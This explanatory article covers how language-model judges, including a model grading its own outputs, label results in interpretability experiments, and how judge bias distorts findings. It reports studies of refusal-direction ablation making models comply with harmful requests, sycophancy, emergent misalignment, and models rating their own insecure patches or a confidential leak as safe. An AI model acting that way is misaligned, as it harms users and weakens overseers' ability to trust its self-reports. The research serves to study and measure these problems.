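# Self-judged labels in interpretability experiments, and when a model grading its own outputs can be trusted

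## Where do a model's verdicts enter an interpretability experiment?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Much current work concerns language models. A researcher records a model's internal activity, changes part of it, and compares the text the model writes with and without the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour.

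A researcher who has changed a model and collected a thousand replies still has to determine which of them are refusals, flattery or bad advice. Labelling by hand is slow and costs money, so researchers often use a judge, which is a language model or a smaller classifier that reads an output and assigns a label. Sometimes the judge is the same model that wrote the output, in which case the labels are self-judged. Checking either kind of judge requires gold labels, which come from careful human annotation and can themselves be wrong.

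### Changing a model on purpose

An experiment might test whether removing certain attention heads makes a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to side with the user against the facts.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, handles text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers are its activations. Every layer reads the list and adds to it, so the total after layer $\ell$ is the starting value plus everything the layers have written so far. Barez and colleagues set this out as

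$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, small units that carry information from one token's position to another's, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block that transforms each position separately. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without directly changing the others, although the outputs of later layers may change as a result.

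An intervention is any deliberate change to this activity. Ablation removes part of it, for example by setting a head's output to zero or to its average value. Directional ablation removes only the part of each activation $x$ that lies along one direction $\hat r$, by computing $x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applied this to chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests, and they began to comply. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the second run's output shifts toward the first's. Steering adds a vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers use all of these to test a proposed circuit, which is a set of components and connections that jointly produce a behaviour. Each condition of such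 a test is called an arm, such as the unaltered model, the model without the chosen heads, or the model without some randomly chosen heads.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ran a nearly identical experiment on sycophancy. In the test prompts, a user states a belief about a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Agreeing with a wrong belief counts as sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 attention heads, Pandey selected 13 that ranked high both when a user held a wrong belief and when the model assessed a false statement on its own. Zeroing them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. Pandey interprets these heads as carrying a "this statement is wrong" signal that the model needs to resist agreeing. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, zeroing the corresponding set lowered agreement by 61 points. The direction of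 the effect therefore depends on the model and can be learned only by counting how many replies are labeled sycophantic.

### Sorting, filtering, scoring

Labels do their earliest work before anyone touches the model. The usual recipe for finding a behaviour's direction, which Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, also follow, sorts examples into a positive and a negative group and averages the activations at one layer within each. With $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ for the two averages, the direction is

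$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-.$$

This is a difference-in-means direction, and a mislabelled example lands in the wrong average.

Whether an experiment needs a judge to label its examples depends on whether it sorts inputs or outputs. Arditi and colleagues sorted 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions drawn from existing datasets. Pandey sorted prompts by whether the user's stated belief matched the trivia answer. In both cases the label describes the input, so the researcher knows it before the model responds. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, sorted outputs instead. They asked a model a factual question, objected politely to its answer, and had a language model judge whether the answers before and after the objection were correct. They labeled an example sycophantic if the first answer was correct and the second was incorrect. They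 then trained a linear classifier on each head's activations to predict that label, ranked the heads by the classifier's accuracy, and used its weights as the steering direction. The judge's errors therefore directly affect which heads look important.

The same study shows labels acting as a gate. Its sycophancy rate is

$$\frac{\text{first answer correct, second incorrect}}{\text{first answer correct}},$$

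so a question counts only if the model got it right to begin with. For Gemma-3-4B on the TruthfulQA benchmark, 31% of answers stayed correct and 21% flipped to incorrect. The rest were wrong from the start and dropped out, which leaves a rate of about 21/52, or 40%. If the judge misreads a first answer, the case wrongly enters or leaves the denominator. The gate can also move between arms: first-answer accuracy was 52.4% in the unaltered model and 54.8% after steering the attention heads, so the two sycophancy rates rest on somewhat different sets of questions.

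Other studies filter out incoherent answers, since an intervention can damage a model's writing. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics, routinely applies this filter, with varying cut-offs. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) requires a coherence score above 50 out of 100. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses the same cut-off in most experiments and 99 in others. The order of its steps also matters, as the code first discards off-task answers, such as Python code or recipes, then incoherent ones, then any without a numeric alignment score. It then counts the remaining answers with alignment scores below 30 as misaligned.

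Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use labels both to choose where to intervene and to score the behaviour afterwards. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each fine-tune, they derived a misalignment direction from fifty pairs of aligned and misaligned replies that had passed a review for alignment, coherence and meaning, and used it to rank 368 heads. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model, and a DeepSeek-based judge scored fresh replies for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

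It is easy to overlook how such a count treats incoherent replies. Haseeb and Tahir keep them in the denominator as non-cases, so an intervention that broke the model would also lower the rate. That did not happen here, as coherent replies rose from 109 to 115 out of 144 in the medical arm. But dropping incoherent replies, as *Conditional misalignment* does, changes the size of the medical effect. The rate then goes from 56 of 109 to 33 of 115, a fall of about 23 points instead of 16. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested a method that ablates heads to reduce social bias. One arm returned 31% unclassifiable text, and its apparent drop in unfairness came from the model breaking.

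### What does the labelling

String matching is the grading method that takes the least compute. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The rule is transparent and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful, and it counts gibberish without a stock phrase as compliance. They therefore added a trained classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which labels a reply safe or unsafe. Such a classifier processes the whole reply but detects only the distinction it learned in training.

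A general language model will label almost anything one can describe, so it has become the default judge for behaviours like sycophancy or misalignment that have no stock phrases. Its instructions can be minimal. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* uses an alignment prompt from earlier work that requests a single number from 0 to 100 and describes only the two ends of the scale, in a few words each. Two competent judges can then differ on how high to score the same outputs. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a Qwen2.5-14B judge agreed with independent validation labels 87.0% of the time, ranging from 82.0% to 92.0% across types of task. A second judge, Gemma-3-27B, labelled more outputs as successes, but the main pattern of which steering methods worked best stayed the same. This result supports comparisons between methods more than it supports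 the success rate itself.

Experimenters can reduce a judge's bias by hiding which completion is expected to show the effect. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do interpretability research, gives a GPT-4o judge three completions, labeled A, B and C in shuffled order: one from the unaltered model, one under the proposed intervention, and one under a random intervention of equal size. The judge rates each for the target concept and for whether it still does the task, and flags collapsed text separately.

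### When the subject model is the judge

Using the subject model as the judge avoids the need for a second model, and the subject model may also have information that another judge lacks. Under what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, a model interpreting itself may reach internal variables that an outside observer of its behaviour could not reliably recover. The evidence they survey is mixed. Models sometimes detect when a researcher injects a concept into their activations, but in another experiment models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) no better than that of other models. They conclude that such access is possible for some tasks but unreliable in general.

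"The model graded itself" can describe several quite different set-ups, however, and the hypothesis does not bear equally on all of them.

The researcher asks the model, in the same conversation and right after its reply, whether it has just given in to the user. The model still has the whole exchange in its context, including the user's pressure. If that pressure produced the sycophantic answer, it can also bias the verdict.

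In a fresh conversation, the researcher pastes the exchange into a new prompt and asks for a label. The model processes its old answer as quoted text, much as an outside judge would, which removes most of the reason to think it has privileged access. Its labels can still be skewed by self-preference, the known tendency of a judge to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

The intervention may also still be active when the model judges. Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a piece of code that edits activations on every pass through the model. Unless someone detaches it, the model judges replies with the same attention heads ablated as when it wrote them. The ablation could then change the label even if it leaves the reply just as sycophantic. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) locates scoring biases in a judge's activations and shifts them by intervening on those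 activations. Hooks can also detach unnoticed, as they did in an early run of Alam's, where the results looked exactly like a real finding of no effect.

A sibling model is another size from the subject's family or another fine-tune of the same base. Its labels are not strictly self-judged, but it may share much of the subject's training and so perhaps its blind spots. Whether a judge counts as a sibling can depend on how the intervention is implemented. Arditi and colleagues show that writing directional ablation permanently into the weights has the same effect as applying it with a hook at inference time. If the weights are edited, the original checkpoint is a sibling of the model it judges, whereas with a hook it would be the same model with the intervention switched off.

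### Outcomes that need no judge

Some experiments avoid the whole business. If a question has an exact answer, a multiple-choice letter for instance, one compares the output with the key. If the behaviour comes down to a choice between two tokens, one need not generate text at all. Before choosing a token the model assigns every candidate a raw score, its logit, and the logit difference is

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-),$$

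where $y^+$ is the token that expresses the behaviour and $y^-$ the alternative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) scores steering this way, computing $m$ with and without the vector.

Pandey's activation patching works on the same measure. The procedure first records every head's activations on a clean prompt, in which the user's belief is correct. It then runs the corrupted prompt, in which the belief is wrong, inserts one head's clean activations, and notes the shift in logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Repeating this for each head gives a ranking with no judge anywhere in it. On Gemma-2-2B, Pandey made one such ranking for sycophancy and another for the assessment of false statements, and their top fifteens had ten heads in common. To put patching results on a common scale one can use the recovery formula in *How do LLMs Compute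 Verbal Confidence* (2026):

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%.$$

With a logit difference of 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 1 after patching, recovery is 2/4, or 50%.

The logit difference is continuous, so it can show effects that a yes-or-no count misses. Qwen3-8B agreed with the user on 100% of Pandey's held-out prompts, and two kinds of ablation didn't change that rate, but patching the shared heads still shifted the logit difference by −0.31. The logit difference can also shift without changing the model's answers. In Mistral-7B, Pandey ablated all the heads and then restored the top shared ones, which moved the logit difference from −1.43 to −0.87. The model still agreed 0% of the time however many of these heads were restored, so a researcher who measured only the logits would report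 a causal effect on sycophancy that users would never see.

Free-form replies are harder to grade because the first few words often don't settle the verdict. In an example from Genadi and colleagues, the model that holds its ground opens with "I understand your doubt, but actually", and they point out that a model can apologise without giving up the correct fact. Haseeb and Tahir avoid relying on a single token by comparing the average log-probability per token of a whole misaligned reply with that of an aligned one. This also needs no judge at the time of measurement, but both replies are fixed in advance, and Haseeb and Tahir caution that the measure does not directly estimate how often the model generates misaligned text. On ten validation prompts, the shift from the original model was almost identical for the medical, finance and sports fine-tunes (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290). In free generation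 on a different and larger set of prompts, the finance model was misaligned 34.5% of the time and the other two about 27%. A person or an automated judge has to read the replies to measure what a model does in free generation.

### Scoring the judge

An audit compares the judge's labels with gold labels on a sample of the outputs under study. Its raw result is a confusion matrix, a table of four counts.

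| | Judge: case | Judge: not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: case | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Gold: not a case | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge labels as cases, TP/(TP + FN). The false-positive rate is the share of true non-cases that it labels as cases, FP/(FP + TN), and specificity is one minus that. Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. It equals 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose labels carry no information, and falls below 0 for a judge that is systematically wrong. Cohen's kappa starts from agreement. If $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which judge and gold labels agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each says "case", then

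$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose 5 of 100 replies are sycophantic, and a judge labels every reply "no". It agrees with the gold labels on 95 of them. Chance agreement is also 0.95, because the gold labels are "no" 95% of the time and the judge's always are, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0. A second judge finds 4 of the 5 sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 6 of the other 95.

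| | Always "no" | Finds 4 of 5, flags 6 wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0 | 0.06 |
| J | 0 | 0.74 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

Choosing a judge by agreement would favor the useless one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme case from practice, in which 8.3% of 1,000 outputs were violations. One judge had 90% accuracy and a J of 0.49. The other was better at telling violations from the rest, with a J of 0.61, but had only 85% accuracy.

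They also prefer J to kappa, because kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. If the second judge in the table kept its sensitivity and false-positive rate but graded a sample that was half sycophantic, its kappa would rise from 0.50 to 0.74, while its J would not change. This matters for interventions, which are often meant to make a behaviour rarer. If the misalignment rates that Haseeb and Tahir report for their sports model are right, a judge that always answered "no" would agree with gold labels on 58% of replies from the unmodified model and on 89% after the head replacement.

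## Is a model a worse judge of its own outputs than another model?

A judge's J may depend on who wrote the text it grades. When the subject model is also the judge, it grades only its own outputs, so an audit of the same judge on other models' outputs may not carry over. In most research on this problem, a model scores answers for quality or picks the better of two, and researchers check whether it favours its own. An interpretability experiment usually needs a simpler judgement, such as whether the model refused or gave in to the user, and it is far from obvious that favouritism about quality leads to errors in that kind of judgement.

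### A high score for oneself may be deserved

Suppose a model gives its own answers 8 out of 10 on average and another model's answers 7. The gap could come from favouritism or from its answers being better. Having the other model score both sets doesn't settle which, since it may favour its own answers too, or may be a poor judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found a case where comparing two judges wrongly suggested that one slightly favored its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each answered 500 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, and then each judged the pairs of answers. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time with Qwen as judge and 50.0% with Llama as judge. A reference verdict pooled from three other models gave Qwen's answers a 54.5% win rate, so by that standard Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

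Their repair is the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. Assume each answer has a true quality, and that judge A's score equals this quality plus a bias $b_A$ that applies only to A's own answers. If $\delta$ is the quality gap between A's answer and B's, then A picks its own with probability $\sigma(\delta + b_A)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score is the average difference over all instructions $x$:

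$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\right].$$

In practice, one takes the win rate A gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate the reference gives them. For Qwen above, that is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points.

The subtraction doesn't remove quality entirely, because the same bias changes the win rate less when A's answers are already far better. A bias of 0.4 lifts A's win rate from 50% to about 60% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% when $\delta = 3$.

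Poor judging can also produce a high DBG score. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14B version scored 2.1%. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, and suggest that this is because they are better judges. But a judge that chose at random would give its own answers half the wins. If the reference gave the 0.5B model's answers 8% of the wins, a random judge would get a DBG score of 42 points without any favouritism.

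The "gold" verdict comes from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, not from human annotators. On 100 instructions, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with the humans' 63%. The DBG scores of 0.6 and 4.8 points among the reasoning models tested are weak evidence, because the gold verdict can be off by three points.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead, and a regression. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 completions, written by nine models for 596 prompts, on six dimensions such as helpfulness and faithfulness. The same nine models then rated everything. Writing $S$ for the human score and $\tilde S$ for judge $j$'s score, the model is

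$$\tilde S = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{own}} + \lambda_F\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{family}} + \eta_d + \varepsilon.$$

The term $a_j$ accounts for the judge's leniency toward all models, $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores track human scores, and $\eta_d$ allows for differences between dimensions. The term $\gamma_j$ is the extra score the judge gives its own completions, and $\lambda_F$ is the extra score it gives those of other models in its family. With $\beta_j = 0.8$, $\gamma_j = 0.25$ and the other terms at zero, a completion that humans score 0.5 would get 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

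The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own completions, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower, most of all on faithfulness. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where nearly all average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard of closely matched models. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, though Llama and Mistral judges did not. This is a reason to be careful about using a model from the same family as the independent judge.

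Even 0.02 may be partly an artefact, because noise in the human scores can inflate $\gamma_j$, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. Chance-corrected agreement among their annotators was low, averaging 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Noise in $S$ flattens the slope, so the own-work term picks up real quality differences that the slope misses. If noise cut the slope from 0.8 to 0.5, and the judge's completions really were 0.05 better, $\gamma_j$ would be 0.015 too high. However, the pattern persisted when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from unrelated families, and when they controlled for length.

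### Recognising one's own text

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to self-preference. Papers on the subject still open with this intuitive explanation. But they measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own text and for other models' text, and differences in quality can distort that comparison.

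Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored twenty other models' answers to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answer against an equal one from another model, in both orders. The researchers counted a model as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline from theRATE of such preferences, namely how often the same model picked a designated answer out of two equal answers by others. The baseline corrects for general tastes, such as a preference for long answers or bullet points.

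Some self-preference remained, but it no longer looked general. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a bias near zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.307, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others' answers, with a bias of −0.229. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was one of the three near zero, but it chose the same answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, regardless of who wrote it, so its score reflects sensitivity to order rather than fairness.

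"Equal" here means that GPT-5 and Gemini rated the answers as equal, and the two models' scores correlated only moderately, at 0.66. When Yang and colleagues checked the pairing on deliberately hard cases, human experts agreed with it 80% of the time. A judge that applies different standards from GPT-5 and Gemini could still look biased towards itself because its own answers better meet those standards, which might be reasonable.

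A researcher can't assume that a particular subject model favours its own text just because language models tend to, and the model may even judge itself harshly. Style seems to account for part of any self-preference. When Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same breezy style, the base Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score, a measure of self-preference, fell from 18.7% to 7.2%.

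### Where the text sits in the conversation

In all of these studies, the judge reads text with no stated author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text the same and changes where it appears in the conversation. Chat models receive a transcript divided into user and assistant turns, and the format marks anything in an assistant turn as the model's own earlier output.

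Their clearest test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with test suites that check whether a proposed fix, or patch, works. A model wrote a patch and then rated its correctness under three conditions. The table gives each condition's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one.

| Condition | Where the patch sits | AUROC |
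|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a user turn of a new conversation, with no author named | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn, followed by a request to rate it | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

The model put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order when it rated patches in a fresh conversation, compared with 11% when it wrote and rated the patch in one go. The errors increased mainly because ratings rose much more for broken patches than for working ones, which makes the rating less sensitive to failures.

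Off-policy controls test whether the assistant-turn prompts are simply worse prompts. In these controls, the experimenters insert a fixed text from another source into the assistant turn as though the judge had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats. Across pairs of models, the inflation was concentrated where the rater had written the patch, so something about having produced the text matters beyond the layout of the prompt.

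Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In the baseline format, Khullar and colleagues described the patch as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author, and average harmfulness ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten. Having the model reason more before rating didn't reliably help.

Judgments of risk sometimes shifted drastically. One test planted comments in a code repository that lured models into writing insecure patches, and in one setting models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

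Neither of the two self-attributed conditions is consistently worse. Same-turn rating gave the lowest AUROC on code correctness, but approvals of insecure code rose most in the previous-turn format. The effect also isn't universal. In a side experiment on essays the judges had not written, the published ranking puts three of ten models on the self-favouring side and seven on the self-critical side.

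A pipeline that grades each output in a fresh context matches the baseline condition, where the model did well, and Khullar's group recommend this set-up as the remedy. Whether a pipeline matches the baseline depends on how the grading script formats the exchange, though. A script that quotes the exchange in a user message reproduces the baseline. If the script instead reuses the chat history, leaves the reply in the assistant turn and appends "was that sycophantic?", it reproduces the previous-turn condition, even if the researcher thinks of the grading as a separate step. Reusing the history is tempting because it is easy to code and saves computation.

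The second format has an extra risk in an ablation experiment, because the bias is strongest for text the judge itself produced. If the unaltered model does the grading, it wrote the replies in the unaltered arm, but the replies in the ablated arm come from a model that behaves differently. The judge might then overlook more sycophancy in the unaltered arm, so an ablation that had no effect on sycophancy would appear to have increased it. This is an extrapolation from Khullar's off-policy results, since those experiments didn't alter any model's internals.

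Models also differ in how often they repeat an earlier mistake after being shown the right answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took wrong answers that four open-weight models had given from memory, replayed each one as a confident earlier assistant turn, and then supplied documents containing the right answer. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano repeated its old mistake in 27.5% of responses. The other three, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, did so in 3% or fewer.

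The fresh-context result cannot rule out favouritism already present in the baseline. Khullar's group define self-attribution bias as the change from that baseline, so any favouritism in it cancels out. The AUROC of 0.99 is some reassurance, since it is measured against the test suite, but AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. A judge that added two points to all its own patches would still score 0.99, and would pass more broken ones at any fixed cut-off.

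### The case for letting a model grade itself

A model that can solve a problem is well placed to recognise a correct solution, including its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The informative pairs are those with exactly one correct answer, because there is then a right choice that doesn't depend on style.

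Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. The stronger models also chose their own answers more often, usually correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on the mathematics set, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. The researchers call choosing one's own answer when it is correct "legitimate self-preference".

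When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the same judge still chose its own in 86% of the mathematics pairs and 73% of the factual ones. The two results are compatible because a strong solver is seldom wrong, so most of its self-selections can be correct even if it usually picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose the judge's answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 40. If it picks itself in 940 of the first group and 34 of the second, then 940 of its 974 self-selections are correct, or 96.5%. Yet its false-positive rate is 34/40, or 85%, and its J is only 0.13.

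The 86% may reflect repeated error rather than favouritism. The model has already failed these problems, and if it reworks one while judging and makes the same mistake, it will accept the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. A test could separate the two explanations by giving the judge rival answers that contain its own mistake and checking whether it accepts them as readily as its own answers. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect, which fits repeated error at least as well as favouritism.

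For interpretability, this second mechanism may matter more than favouritism. Genadi's sycophancy labels, for example, depended on a judge marking replies correct or incorrect. A model that holds a false belief will state it, and the same model may well mark that reply correct, even when grading in a fresh context.

Giving the judge the correct answer helps. In the main experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, the judge's prompt contained the question, the benchmark answer with accepted variants, and the response, but omitted which model had responded and under what condition. The judge only had to sort the response into categories such as "gives the correct answer" or "names the earlier wrong answer". gpt-oss-120b did most of the labelling, and Gemma-4-31B labelled gpt-oss's own outputs plus a random fifth of the rest, so that no model was the only judge of its own outputs.

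They also checked both judges against a strict string-matching rule on 1,770 outcomes from their smaller experiments. gpt-oss agreed with the rule on 96.6% of outcomes (kappa 0.94) and Gemma on 95.9% (kappa 0.93). Excluding each judge's own outputs left both kappas unchanged to two decimal places.

The test had little power to detect harm from self-grading, so it is weak evidence that there is none. Going by the study's list of runs, each judge had written only about 72 of the 1,770 responses. Even if gpt-oss had disagreed with the rule on a fifth of its own outputs, about six times its overall rate, removing all its own outputs would have raised its kappa only from 0.94 to about 0.95. The audit does support the claim that a judge given the answer can sort short factual responses almost as a string rule would. No humans labelled these outcomes, and most of the disagreements were over responses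 that the rule couldn't parse.

String rules are not a neutral standard. In another of the study's runs, a wrong hint seemed to cut the number of correct responses from 154 in 400 to none. Every response scored as wrong actually gave the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested and the parser failed to remove. Whether a response included the marker happened to vary with the hint. With the marker removed, all 800 responses were scored as correct.

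### From quality scores to behaviour labels

A model that overrates its own essays may still report accurately whether it refused a request, because "refused" describes what a reply does without judging whether the reply is good. "Sycophantic", "misaligned" and "insecure" describe faults, so a model that is lenient towards its own work would miss cases. The more a label implies criticism, the more we should expect self-preference to bias it.

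The evidence roughly fits this, with large gaps. The approval decisions in *Self-Attribution Bias* were categorical (approve, block or escalate), and they changed a great deal, but only when the patch appeared in the assistant's turn. In *Play Favorites*, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness, which had three grades and is the closest of the six dimensions to a yes-or-no label. On Pagadala's label "names the earlier wrong answer", which is almost purely descriptive, the two judges reached kappas of 0.92 and 0.87 against the string rule over all outputs. None of these studies uses human labels to compare a subject model with an outside judge on the same refusals or the same flattery.

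When a yes-or-no label comes from applying a cut-off to a score, a small bias changes few labels unless many replies score near the cut-off. The emergent-misalignment cut-off, for example, is an alignment score below 30 out of 100. If a judge raised the scores of its own replies by two points, roughly the size of the effect in *Play Favorites*, it would miss only the misaligned replies that deserved a 28 or 29. A model that gives mostly very high or very low scores would hardly be affected. In a forced choice between equally good answers, as in Yang's experiment, every case is at the cut-off, which helps explain why biases of 0.2 or 0.3 appear there.

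For a causal claim, the size of the judge's error matters less than whether it is the same in every arm of the experiment. If a model misses a tenth of its own sycophantic replies both with and without the ablation, the measured effect shrinks a little, but missing a larger share in one arm can make the ablation appear to have an effect when it has none.

### Does another judge do better?

Having a different model judge the outputs removes a model's favouritism towards its own text, but the choice of judge can determine the result.

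*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) studies what happens when a critic challenges a model's answers. Its causal-reasoning set contains 1,000 short cases, each with a trap such as mistaking correlation for cause. The net effect of a critique is the number of wrong answers the model repairs minus the number of right answers it abandons. In one comparison, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 each judged the same responses from five models.

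Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net effect was +30 under GPT-4o and −11 under GPT-5.2. The share of its right answers that it appeared to abandon rose from 17.1% to 33.3%, although not a word of its output had changed. Chang and Geng sort models into four types according to that share and to the ratio of abandoned to repaired answers, and three of the five changed type:

| Model | With GPT-4o as judge | With GPT-5.2 as judge |
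|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Discerning | Discerning |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Discerning | Sycophantic |
| GPT-3.5 | Volatile | Sycophantic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Discerning | Cautious |
| GPT-4o | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

"Discerning" and "volatile" models repair more answers than they abandon, while "cautious" and "sycophantic" ones do the opposite. So the net effect changed sign for all three models that changed type. If the critique had been an ablation, researchers using the two judges would have reached opposite conclusions about whether it helped or hurt.

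Chang and Geng interpret this as a weak judge missing sycophancy that a strong judge detects. They may be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is correct, and the strong judge being newer and about seventeen times as expensive is weak evidence that it is more accurate on this task. Settling the question requires human labels on the disputed cases. The last row slightly favours self-grading, because GPT-4o put its own responses in the least flattering category, as GPT-5.2 did.

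### Errors that judges have in common

A panel of judges should reduce the effect of biases that only one member has, such as a preference for its own text. If one member in five favours its own text, the other four can outvote it. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most members make on the same items.

Suppose each judge mislabels 20% of replies. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong on 10.4% of replies, and a large enough panel is almost never wrong. Now suppose every judge is wrong on the same 10% of replies, perhaps because a polite apology looks like capitulation to all of them, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each judge's overall error rate is still 20%, a majority of three is wrong on 13.1% of replies, and a panel of any size is wrong on at least 10%.

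Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much overlap there really is. They gave 32 models three sets of language-inference questions, which ask for instance whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had labelled each question, so the target was the full spread of human answers. For a panel they computed its average squared distance from that spread, $\mathcal{E}$, and asked how many randomly drawn human labels would come equally close. If a single human label has expected squared error $J_h$, then $m$ labels have $J_h/m$, and the panel is worth

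$$\nu = \frac{J_h}{\mathcal{E}}$$

humans. ($J_h$ is unrelated to Youden's J.) The 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three sets. On a simpler count, which considers only whether each judge's answer was right or wrong, they amounted to about two independent votes.

The arithmetic of averages explains why adding judges stops helping. If $\bar v$ is the average variance of one judge's error and $\rho$ the average covariance between two judges' errors as a share of $\bar v$, the average of $m$ judges has variance

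$$V_m = \bar v\left[\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\rho\right].$$

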